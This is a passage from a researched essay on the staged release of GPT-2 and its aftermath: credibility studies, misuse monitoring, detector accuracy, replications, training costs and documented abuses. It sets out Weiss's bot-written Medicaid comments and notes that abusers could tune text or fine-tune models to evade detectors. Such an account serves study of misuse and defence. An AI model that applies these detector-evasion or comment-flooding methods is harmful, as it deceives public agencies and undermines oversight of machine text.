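That argument is sound but limited, because it used OpenAI's own previous release as the baseline, a small-scale example of the "boiling frog" effect. The significant jump in credibility came between the 355M and 774M models, and OpenAI had published the 774M model two months before the automated study measured that jump. If OpenAI had run the study earlier, the same reasoning would have counted against the August release.

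The study was also narrow, since every article began with the same sentence about the same event. Kreps and McCain tested the models one after another instead of assigning readers to them at random, so some of the difference could have come from who took part. They reported no score for a real article on the new scale, which makes 6.91 hard to interpret. They also expected the small difference between the two largest models to become significant with more readers. The evidence supports a small effect on whether people believed an article, but doesn't show whether they changed their minds or passed it on.

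### Extremist text and the search for misuse

At Middlebury, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested what happened when someone fine-tuned GPT-2 for a harmful purpose. They fine-tuned a separate version on writing from each of four movements (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist), then generated about 50 texts from each version using the same opening phrase. They compared the texts' vocabulary with that of the sources and checked whether software could sort the texts by ideology.

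The altered models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources, and their texts fell into fairly clear groups. But the texts sometimes strayed from the intended position. The white supremacist version produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its sources had set out opposing arguments to rebut them. The researchers thought such lapses might not matter much, because extremists often try to overwhelm discussions under popular videos and posts, where a comment needs the right tone and some connection to the subject but not a consistent argument.

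The study showed that a group with some technical skill and a stock of its own writing could produce much more of it. Newhouse and colleagues had not yet tested whether the texts would persuade or recruit anyone, which is a harder test than sorting texts by vocabulary. Their result still mattered for the release decision, because it meant that tests of GPT-2 as published would understate what people could do with it. In November, OpenAI listed the finding alongside its reasons for releasing the full model. To explain why the finding should not delay publication, it said only that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

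Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. After the announcement, they found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, including a small number with explicit plans. They found no malicious code in circulation and no one who seemed able to carry out an attack of any sophistication. The discussion, which they attributed to media attention, had declined by the May release. By November, they had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had started to build the tools. They concluded that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had first thought.

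OpenAI had changed its view because of evidence, as a staged release is supposed to allow, but the evidence was thin. Skilled groups do not plan in public, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, though they did not say for what purpose. The trial of the larger models was also short. By 5 November, the 774M version had been available to download for only 11 weeks, and Solaiman and colleagues wrote that it takes a long time to make a language model a working part of an online campaign. Programmers had already built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord, and spammers could use these tools as easily as hobbyists could.

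### Why 95% accuracy was too low

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, websites could remove abusive posts and publication would carry less risk. OpenAI's first detector, from May, used how often words and pairs of words appeared in a text. In tests on an equal mix of human and machine text, where guessing would be right half the time, it was right 88% of the time for text from the 124M model but only 74% for text from the 1.5B model.

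Accuracy also depended on GPT-2's settings for choosing words. When the model could choose only from the 40 likeliest next words, the same detector was right 97% of the time on text from the smallest model and 93% on text from the largest. Restricting the choice makes the text more predictable, which leaves a pattern for software to find. But in a study that Solaiman and colleagues cite, people found such text harder to recognise than text from less restricted settings. Paid online workers did no better than chance, while university students who had first gone through examples as a group did much better.

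For the November release, OpenAI built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text. It recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy in the main tests, which used 510-token passages. Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, so short comments and posts were harder to judge. Detectors trained on a large model's writing worked well on smaller models, but those trained on small models did worse on large ones. This made the texts OpenAI had published in May valuable, because defenders could use them to prepare for the full model before it was available.

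In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The figure is so high because most posts are human. Suppose a website receives a million posts and 1% of them, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind will catch 9,500 of the synthetic posts, but it will also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones. Only 9,500 of its 59,000 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

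The general formula, where p is the share of posts that are synthetic and e is the error rate for both kinds of post, is

share of flags that are correct = p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

| Error rate for both kinds of post | Synthetic posts caught | Human posts wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

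A website that deleted everything the first detector flagged would remove about five genuine posts for every synthetic one, and the ratio would be worse if synthetic text were rarer. This example assumes equal error rates, but a website's operator could set the detector to flag fewer posts and accept that it would miss more synthetic ones.

A weak detector is more useful for judging whole accounts than for judging single posts. If the 5% detector checked 20 posts from one account, it would flag about 19 if GPT-2 had written them all and about one if a person had. Real errors are not fully independent, because a person with an unusual style might be flagged repeatedly. The Middlebury team still saw promise in this approach. They tried another laboratory's detector on texts from their fine-tuned models and found, in a small sample, that it missed most of these texts but almost never flagged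 human writing. If such a detector flagged even 1% or 2% of a group's posts, investigators would have reason to look more closely.

Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to rely on other signs as well, such as how quickly an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. These signs, which websites already used against human spammers, keep working however good the text becomes. OpenAI published its new detector but warned that abusers could test their texts against it and adjust them until they passed. Abusers could also fine-tune the model to evade detection. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the May detector, the detector's accuracy fell to 76%.

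### Who copied GPT-2

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by training their own models to match it. It did not name them all. It found such conversations hard to arrange because they involved other organisations' secrets and it often didn't know whom to approach. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they mostly could not find out how far other replication efforts had got. OpenAI was therefore deciding how long to wait without knowing how soon somebody else would publish.

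In May, three months after OpenAI's announcement, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced GROVER, a news-writing model. It resembled GPT-2 but wrote articles to fit details such as a title and an author's name. In the team's tests, its propaganda could seem more plausible to readers than propaganda written by people. The team held back the larger versions at first and gave other researchers early access, much as OpenAI was doing.

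The GROVER team, however, argued that developers should release large generators because these are the best defence against their own output. Their largest model recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's later results weakened this argument. RoBERTa, which is not designed to generate text, was consistently better at detecting GPT-2's output than a version of GPT-2 of equal capacity. Defenders needed plenty of text from the full model, but not necessarily its weights.

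Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, came close to ending the delay in June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes how he trained a model of the full size during April and May. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with this kind of model or the specialised chips he used. Google lent him the chips through a programme for researchers, including a cluster that he thought more powerful than OpenAI's own machine. The work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second version, and he promised to release the full-size one on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

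He changed his mind after talking with other researchers. Although it was the right size, his model was also much weaker than he had thought, and he doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest version. He still worried that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one, and he thought releasing it would undermine his message. OpenAI had no power to stop him, so the delay depended on his goodwill, and he held back because he had asked for objections and found them persuasive.

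Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their copy of the model. *OpenGPT-2* reported that neither student had any experience with language models. The GROVER team had been cautious about its weights but had published its code, and adapting that code saved the students much of the work. They collected their own training text from links on Reddit, following OpenAI's description. Google again provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices.

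Gokaslan and colleagues had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers about technical details, without success. They gave two reasons for releasing the weights. First, OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being difficult to copy, and if two beginners could copy it, many others could too. Second, like the GROVER team, they thought defenders needed large models to recognise machine-generated text. The first reason was stronger. Their model achieved perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard datasets, which is good evidence that the two were comparable, although they did not test whether readers found its articles equally credible.

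Other companies were training larger models. In August, the chip maker NVIDIA trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the model OpenAI was withholding. In September, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and gave users more control over the style and subject of the text.

### How long the full-size model was out of reach

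*OpenGPT-2*, the Brown students' post, appeared between 20 and 31 August 2019. It mentions OpenAI's release of the 774M model on 20 August, and Solaiman and colleagues date the post to August. That was 187 to 198 days after OpenAI's announcement on 14 February. OpenAI published its own full model after 264 days, so for the last nine to eleven weeks of the delay, anyone who wanted a model of GPT-2's size and roughly its quality could download one.

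The delay was shorter for people who could train a model themselves. Jeremy Howard had guessed in February that another organisation would need at least a couple of months, and GROVER appeared after about three. A government or a large company could have begun on the day of the announcement without anyone outside knowing. Someone with no technical skill may have gained little even from OpenGPT-2, because they would have needed someone else to build a simple interface for it. OpenAI's policy mostly affected people who could run a model but not train one.

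### The falling cost of a GPT-2-class model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now publishes free teaching software, has tracked the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026), he estimated that the original training cost about $43,000. He assumed that OpenAI used 32 of Google's specialised chips for 168 hours, at $8 per chip per hour. He took the details from a Reddit discussion and a description of the model on Hugging Face, so the figure is unofficial, but it falls within the range of estimates from 2019.

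| Date | Model | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | Copy of the full GPT-2 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Model slightly better than GPT-2 | 12 hours | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | Model slightly better than GPT-2 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | Model slightly better than GPT-2 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarises Karpathy's post from July 2024. The October figure comes from *nanochat* (2025), a note by the programmer Simon Willison on Karpathy's project of the same name. Willison multiplies 12 hours by a rental price of $24 an hour. The last figure is from Karpathy's own *nanochat* page, where he adds that the cost might be only about $15 on spare capacity that the provider can withdraw at any moment.

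Karpathy changed the design and the training text, so the later models are not copies of GPT-2. He counted a model as equal to GPT-2 when it matched GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on a combination of 22 standard tests. None of those tests measures how well a model writes fake news. The costs cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments or the work of the people who found the improvements.

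Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall in cost. OpenAI's chips would have cost $256 an hour in total, about 11 times the $24 an hour for the machine Karpathy rented in January 2026. Training time fell by a factor of 55, partly because the newer machine was much faster and partly because of better software, methods and data. Together these make the final run nearly 600 times cheaper, equivalent to a 60% fall in cost every year. Better data alone made a large difference in March, when training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 with a change of training text.

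According to Latent Space, Karpathy has since had AI agents make about 700 changes to the training program on their own, and around 20 of these carried over to the larger model. They cut the training time further, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. At $24 an hour, that is about $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

A more familiar figure, that anyone can train GPT-2 for $20, refers only to the smallest version. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes that result, which used Karpathy's software. The 124M model had been public since February 2019, so the figure doesn't apply to the larger versions OpenAI withheld. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a contest to train a model to a fixed standard in the least time, starting from a program for the 124M version. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors reduced the time from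 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR cautioned that models with 100 billion parameters or more may behave very differently, so the cost of copying today's largest models may not fall at the same rate.

Few people would retrain GPT-2 for a harmful purpose in 2026, when they can download far better models for free. But the fall in training costs limits what withholding GPT-2 could have achieved. In 2019, a training run was too expensive for most individuals. That barrier would have disappeared within a few years even if OpenAI had kept the model secret permanently and nobody else had published an equivalent.

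### What the delay bought

The delay made a difference for about six months, and mainly for people who could neither train a model nor find someone to do it for them. OpenAI's forum monitoring suggests that few such people were close to using GPT-2 for harm. They did not visibly misuse the 355M model after May, although readers found its articles only somewhat less credible than the full model's. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, but nobody can measure this directly, and a single well-organised campaign could have changed that conclusion.

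Most of the benefit came from what people learned during the staged release. The record of how strangers used the smaller models depended on publishing in stages, but Kreps and McCain could have run their second study, which used 900 machine-written articles and 600 paid readers, without it. If OpenAI had commissioned that study before the announcement, it would have known in February that readers tended to believe the articles and that the largest model was hardly more convincing than the next largest.

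The preparation was also incomplete. OpenAI had hoped to give the public time to become more sceptical of what it read, but it had no measure of whether this happened, and the readers in October still explained away obvious errors. The best detector was well below the accuracy OpenAI thought necessary. Another few months would probably not have fixed this, since OpenAI expected detection to become harder as models improved.

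OpenAI influenced how others released their models. GROVER's developers held back their larger versions at first, Hugging Face chose not to publish some of its internal models, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, about the size of GPT-2 models that were already public. Salesforce released CTRL with an analysis of the social effects of such models. This restraint was voluntary, so a single group that disagreed could end it, as the Brown students did. Withholding GPT-2 may even have encouraged others to copy it, as Jack Clark later suspected.

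Looking back on the decision in 2024, Clark drew a comparison with financial trading, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). OpenAI could foresee that people would misuse machine-written text, but a six-month delay protects people only if the danger would have arrived in those months, or if they use the time to prepare for it.

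## GPT-2 after full publication: uses and abuses

In the last week of October 2019, days before OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Harvard undergraduate Max Weiss used the smallest version to flood a US government consultation with machine-written comments. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes his method. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), he had learned how much advocacy groups value these consultations and realised how easily a program could distort one.

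The consultation concerned Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments from earlier consultations on similar plans in 17 states, removed duplicates and changed the place names to Idaho ones. He fine-tuned the 124M model on this text with free code and a free Google service. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them, kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, and used a short program to enter them into the agency's web form at random intervals.

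The website began to block his laptop after 897 comments, so he sent the other 104 through machines in Seattle and Frankfurt. In just over four days he supplied 1,001 of the 1,810 comments the agency received, or 55%. On the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

Weiss also paid people on Mechanical Turk to say which comments came from a machine. Of the 198 people who took the survey, 108 passed a first round of obvious examples. Each of those 108 then reviewed 20 comments from a pool of 50 human and 50 machine-written ones. On average they were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They judged 69% of the machine-written comments to be human, and 67% of the human ones. Some real comments looked odder than the fakes because their senders had left in the words "Insert Comment Here", probably from a campaign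 group's template.

In February 2019, neither side had estimated whether sorting GPT-2's output was cheaper than paying people to write. Weiss's figures allow a rough comparison. The sorting took him about eight hours if he read at the pace of his survey respondents, who took 13.5 seconds a comment. Writing 1,001 short comments by hand would take about 50 hours at three minutes each. The saving looks large, although the three minutes is a guess and the comparison leaves out the time Weiss spent cleaning the training text. He put the whole cost of such an attack at under $100.

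Fake comments were already cheap to produce in bulk before GPT-2. Programs that swapped synonyms in fixed sentences had produced most of the 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017. GPT-2 removed the repetition that made those fakes easy to detect, as Eric Zelikman had predicted. But Weiss used a model that had been public since February, so withholding the larger models did nothing to prevent his test.

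### Fake news and impersonation

OpenAI's first prediction was that people would use systems like GPT-2 to write misleading news. Researchers and journalists repeatedly showed that this was possible. In November 2019, a writer for the security company Sophos prompted the model and got a report of a flash flood that included an appeal for donations to a "Blackfoot Disaster Relief Fund". These were all demonstrations, and nobody appears to have documented a fake news campaign written with GPT-2. The state-run fake news sites on record used later models, including Llama 3.

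People did use GPT-2 for impersonation, the second prediction, but openly and often as comedy. *TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) covers tweets from 23 automated accounts that imitated 17 real people. Ten of the accounts used GPT-2 and supplied 3,711 tweets. Nearly half of these came from one parody of dril, a Twitter user famous for absurd jokes, and four of the ten accounts imitated Donald Trump. Fagni and colleagues wrote in August 2020 that GPT-2's posts were already on social media but that there had been "no misuse episode".

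Their search was unlikely to find anyone using GPT-2 to deceive people, because they looked for accounts whose profiles or published code mentioned automatic text generation, and such a person would have left that out. Their collection shows that hobbyists could imitate a public figure's style with GPT-2, but not how many people did so secretly.

### Faked posts on social media

The third prediction was large-scale fake accounts, and these have been documented with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in late 2022. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes 1,140 fake Twitter accounts that appeared to use it. They posted stolen pictures, replied to and reposted one another, promoted suspicious websites and spread harmful comments. Software for recognising machine-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordinated behaviour revealed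 them. OpenAI's researchers had expected in 2019 that websites would have to rely on such signs.

In an earlier and milder case, a program using GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, joined a popular question-and-answer forum on Reddit in the autumn of 2020. People talked with it for a week before they found out what it was. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022) collected 1,204 of its comments in *Deepfake Text Detection*.

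No comparable case with GPT-2 has come to light, although Weiss had shown that it was good enough for short comments. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, offered some reasons. OpenAI had continued to watch forums where people discuss fraud and disinformation, and since the spring of 2019 had found fewer experiments with language models and "no successful deployments". Professional threat analysts whom OpenAI consulted about skilled groups, such as those backed by states, saw no discernible change in these groups' operations. The analysts thought language models might not yet be worth a large investment, because nobody had shown convincingly that the models were much better than existing methods and because it was still hard to control what they wrote about.

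Reliability was another obstacle. Even if a program writes sensibly 99% of the time, a person still has to read every post to catch the bad ones. GPT-2 was far less reliable than that, since Weiss had to reject about half of what he read. GPT-2 also needed fine-tuning to stay on a subject, but the terrorism researchers who had tested it for OpenAI found that GPT-3 did not. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020) reports another demonstration, in which GPT-3 picked up the patterns and intent of extremist writing from a few tweets or paragraphs, and wrote antisemitic text in Russian even when the prompt was in English.

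Text was also only part of a campaign's cost. Speakers at the 2021 Black Hat security conference worked out what it would take to write 1% of the posts on a network that carries 850 million a day, or 8.5 million posts. At 1.5 seconds per post, GPT-3 would need about 150 copies running day and night, each on hardware that cost $50 an hour, for a total of about $65 million a year. They noted that GPT-2 could write millions of messages for little or nothing. But at one post per account per hour, the campaign would need about 350,000 accounts, which it would still have to open and keep from being noticed.

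The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who ran a campaign like Weiss's in 2020 and kept quiet might never have been caught. Weiss added hidden tags to his comments so that the agency could find them afterwards. His survey suggests that without the tags, nobody reading the comments would have known that a machine had written more than half of them.

### Spam and cheap articles

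GPT-2's clearest link to the fourth prediction, spam and phishing, is a trade in cheap web articles. Website owners buy them because pages full of relevant text can rank higher in search results, which brings visitors and advertising money. Dejan Murko wrote on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, that the publication of GPT-2 had prompted his firm to try language models for this market. The firm spent "well over six figures" learning about and training them. The resulting service, Kafkai, left private testing in 2020, and Murko advertised it as the best way to get "cheap and unique content fast".

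Pu and colleagues bought articles from three such services between November 2020 and April 2021.

| Service | Model, according to the company | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Kafkai | OpenAI models including GPT-2, fine-tuned on millions of articles | $129 for 1,000 articles |
| ArticleForge | Fine-tuned GPT-2 and two Google models | $57 for a month's unlimited use |
| AI-Writer | Its own custom models | $400 for 1,000 articles |

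Pu and colleagues could not verify the companies' claims about their models. If the claims are true, GPT-2 was helping to produce articles for about 13 cents each, or less. Some website owners generated text themselves instead of buying it from such companies. A tutorial in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, explained how to fill the pages of an online shop by giving GPT-2 the start of a paragraph about each product and having it write the rest.

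This is real commercial use, but whether it is abuse depends on what the buyer does with the text. A shop that adds product descriptions does little harm, while someone who publishes thousands of pages just to attract clicks makes search results worse. Pu and colleagues warned that customers could use the same services to produce fake reviews or fake news, but didn't report finding any who had. Nobody seems to have traced a phishing campaign to GPT-2 either.

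The purchased articles also tested existing detectors. One detector, which used the full GPT-2 to judge how predictable a text was, had scored 98.5 out of 100 on its original test material but scored only 1.0 on Kafkai's articles. (The score combines the share of machine-written texts a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) Detectors trained on news did much better on news articles from the other two services. One weak detector rose from 19.7 to 85.3 after training on just ten ArticleForge articles and ten human-written ones. A website that knew which service a spammer used could therefore improve its detection quickly, at least until the service changed its model.

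### Suspect science papers

The scientific literature contains a more doubtful case. *Tortured phrases* (2021) investigated papers that replaced standard terms with strange near-synonyms, such as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a statistical method. It focused on one journal, *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, where the median time from submission to acceptance had dropped from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021. It used OpenAI's published GPT-2 detector to test the abstracts of 389 papers that the journal had processed in under 30 days. Of these abstracts, 81% scored at least 0.9 out of 1, compared with only 3% of 139,236 abstracts from the same publisher.

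These figures do not show that GPT-2 wrote the papers, because the detector evidently reacted to machine translation as well. The team took 50 well-written English abstracts, all of which scored below 0.9, and had Google translate them into Chinese and back. Afterwards, 20% scored 0.9 or more, as did 36% of abstracts that Google had translated from a Chinese journal. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) attributes the strange phrases to paraphrasing tools, which people use to hide copied text from plagiarism checks.

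The case is stronger evidence that OpenAI's detector was useful than that its model did harm. A tool that flags 3% of ordinary abstracts can't prove anything about a single paper, but it can identify a journal in which most abstracts score high. When the team looked more closely, it found copied text, stolen images and references to papers that did not exist.

### Personal data in the weights

OpenAI's list of misuses left out a harm that can occur without a malicious user. In December 2020, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Nicholas Carlini of Google and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, showed that GPT-2 had memorised parts of its training text, including people's contact details. The researchers generated 600,000 passages with the model and chose 1,800 that looked memorised, mainly because GPT-2 had assigned them unusually high probabilities. They checked these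 by hand and found that 604 were copied from the training text.

Most of the copied passages were harmless text such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 16 gave private individuals' contact details, such as phone numbers or social media accounts. GPT-2 could also combine unrelated pieces of memorised text into a false accusation. One passage described a real murder but attributed it to a victim of a nightclub shooting.

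The AI Incident Database lists the finding that GPT-2 had memorised personal details (*Incident 357*) alongside harms from AI systems in use, although it came from a research demonstration. Carlini (2020), in *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, explains that the team chose GPT-2 because the model was already public and its training text came from the public web. The team asked permission from the people whose details it mentioned and blacked the details out. GPT-2 had unintentionally preserved some text that had since disappeared from the web, and because the weights are public, nobody can remove personal details such as a phone number from every copy of the model.

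Memorisation also exposed a weakness in staged release, which relied on small models to show what larger ones would do. Carlini's team tested the models on web links that appeared many times in a single training document. Given only the opening that the links shared, the full model reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. The 355M model reproduced about half of those, and the 124M model none. If OpenAI had run this test only on the smallest model, it would have found no memorisation.

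### What people built with GPT-2

Programmers found a use for GPT-2 within months. In July 2019, the makers of TabNine, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, added a version built on GPT-2. Synced (2019) reported that they had trained it on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub and that TabNine supported 23 programming languages. OpenAI had published only the two smallest models by then, so this benefit did not depend on the full model.

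Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University, released the text adventure game AI Dungeon 2 on 5 December 2019, a month after OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model. Players could type any action they liked, and the model continued the story. The game had 100,000 players within a week. Walton told Game Developer that each session downloaded a 5-gigabyte model, and that within a few days the downloads had cost more than $20,000. He had to shut the game down until volunteers built a way for players to share the file among themselves. The game later became a website and a mobile app.

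Brookings, a think tank, listed advanced autocomplete, grammar checking and video game characters among GPT-2's uses. There is no good estimate of how many people used such tools or what they gained.

GPT-2's most lasting use has been as a research subject. Its weights are public and even the full model runs on a single graphics card, so researchers can record and change any of its internal numbers as it runs. In 2022, a team at Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, traced how the smallest version finishes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found 26 components that together pick out "Mary" and suppress "John". The next year, OpenAI used its newer model GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in the full GPT-2, though most of the explanations were poor. Researchers can't do this with a model they reach only through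 a company's servers, because they see its answers but not its internal numbers. In 2026, Andrej Karpathy was still using GPT-2 as the benchmark for his experiments in training models cheaply.

The delay hindered this research little, because the small model was available from the first day and most of the important studies came years later. Permanently withholding the larger models would have hindered it more, especially for people studying how a model's behaviour changes with size.

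### GPT-3 through hosted access

OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private instead of releasing them in stages, as it had with GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020, OpenAI began letting a small group of selected developers use the model on its servers. It reviewed what customers wanted to build and limited how much text they could generate. By March 2022 it had dropped the waiting list.

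Hosted access let OpenAI observe misuse directly, which it had never been able to do with GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse was much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies, neither of which had featured prominently in its early risk assessments.

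OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A trial with longer limits showed that the cap made little difference to how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger. It could correct its mistaken focus on long text because it still controlled the model.

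OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of GPT-3 misuse cases or say how many customers it had, so outsiders could not work out a rate of misuse. It admitted that it had been slow to handle some cases where it had no clear policy. Hosting also did not prevent the Reddit program or, later, the 1,140 Twitter accounts. OpenAI had no logs for GPT-2, so the hundreds of GPT-3 cases do not show that publishing the weights was safer.

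### Jack Clark's reassessment

In June 2024, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, reviewed the GPT-2 decision in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list of benefits and misuses had happened, "but it mostly happened with significantly better AI systems" that came much later. The harms had also been less significant than he expected, at least so far. The most disruptive use was the mass production of poor content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed.

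Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining an "evil OpenAI", an abuser with OpenAI's skills and resources. Few such groups exist, even among intelligence agencies. In his view, misuse became common only when companies offered language models through interfaces that anyone could use. He also accepted a criticism from 2019 that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to support its warnings. It had tested whether readers believed fake news articles, which helped, but it had warned about impersonation without testing it.

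He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired. OpenAI's break with the custom of publishing made people want to prove it wrong, which probably led to more copies than releasing the model would have. He also doubted that withholding could have worked for long. By his rough estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. Even after doubling both figures to be cautious, he concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years.

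The experience made Clark more sceptical of strict regulation. He disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open models harder to release or pause development, because governments seldom give up powers once they have them. He preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI developed, and he still supported a 2019 proposal that governments monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. But he conceded that strong regulation might be necessary if the systems kept improving as he expected, and he wondered whether he and his colleagues were making the same mistakes again.

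GPT-2's record supports Clark on timing. The 2023 network of fake accounts appeared more than three years after OpenAI published the full model, and the state-run sites that used Llama 3 came later still. His point about money also holds, although Kafkai's history suggests that this trade began with GPT-2. The trade has continued since then. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* describes paper mills, companies that still produce fake research papers for scientists who want longer publication lists.

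Simple interfaces explain less than Clark suggests. Weiss was an undergraduate with an old laptop, and he thought a novice programmer could automate the submissions in fewer than a dozen lines of code. Kafkai's makers took on much harder technical work because they expected to be paid. In 2019 and 2020, a lack of incentive may have limited abuse of GPT-2 more than a lack of skill did.

His suspicion about copies fits one of his three examples well, since the Brown students who made OpenGPT-2 wanted to show that OpenAI's strategy could not work. But the makers of GROVER and CTRL showed some of OpenAI's caution, which suggests they were not rebelling against it.

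Clark was right about the direction of costs but slightly early, the same error he had found in the original warning. Karpathy's copy of the full GPT-2, made a month after the essay, still cost more than twice Clark's $250, but by early 2026 a comparable model cost well under $250.

A defender of OpenAI could accept nearly all of this and reply that the warning was right but early, as a useful warning has to be. OpenAI's researchers argued something similar in the GPT-3 paper. They judged that unskilled abusers were not an immediate threat but expected more consistent and controllable models to attract them, which the fake accounts of 2023 confirmed.

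The reply works better for the warning than for the delay. People can remember a warning for years and act on it when the danger comes closer, but the delay had lost most of its effect by August 2019. The warning was also too general for anyone to know what to fix. Weiss's test was specific, and the agency that runs Medicaid said it had added safeguards to its comment system in response, according to Wisconsin Watch (2023). He could run that test because OpenAI had published a model.

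## Meta's decision to publish Llama 3, and the case against it

Meta tried restricting access before it settled on open weights. In November 2022, its researchers released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts, and let the public try it online. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist, on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. When Meta released LLaMA, which had up to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023, researchers had to apply for the weights, and the company offered no commercial licence. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Yann LeCun, who had mocked OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, blamed the hostile reaction to Galactica for these limits.

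Within days, someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, with little effect. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said the attempt to keep LLaMA private "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023. In their US Senate letter (2023), they accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI. But they complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak of LLaMA and seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. As an example, they said that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while LLaMA wrote it. The senators asked whether Meta had considered hosted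 access instead, and whether it had any policy for deciding that a model should not be public.

Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Inside Meta, though, the leak showed how many developers wanted a model they could run and alter themselves. Executives debated the next release in weekly calls. Some feared that someone would use it for hacking, or that customers used to a free product would never pay for one. Zuckerberg heard all sides and decided to publish. Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter.

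Meta continued this policy with Llama 3 in 2024. It released 8B and 70B models in April, then published the 405B model in July along with new versions of the two smaller ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls the three July models Llama 3.1.

### What the licence allowed

Anyone who accepted the licence could use, copy, alter and redistribute Llama 3 without paying, and owned any changes they made. The April and July licences, which Mitchell (2024) compares in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, both required a company to ask Meta's permission if its services had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Fortune (2023) had reported the same limit for Llama 2. The limit affected only the largest technology companies, and a start-up that passed 700 million users after the release would keep its rights.

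Developers also had to credit Llama on their products, and any model they built from it and distributed had to have a name beginning with "Llama". In April, Meta forbade them to use Llama 3 or its output to improve any other large language model. It dropped that rule in July, so a competitor could legally train its own model on the 405B model's answers.

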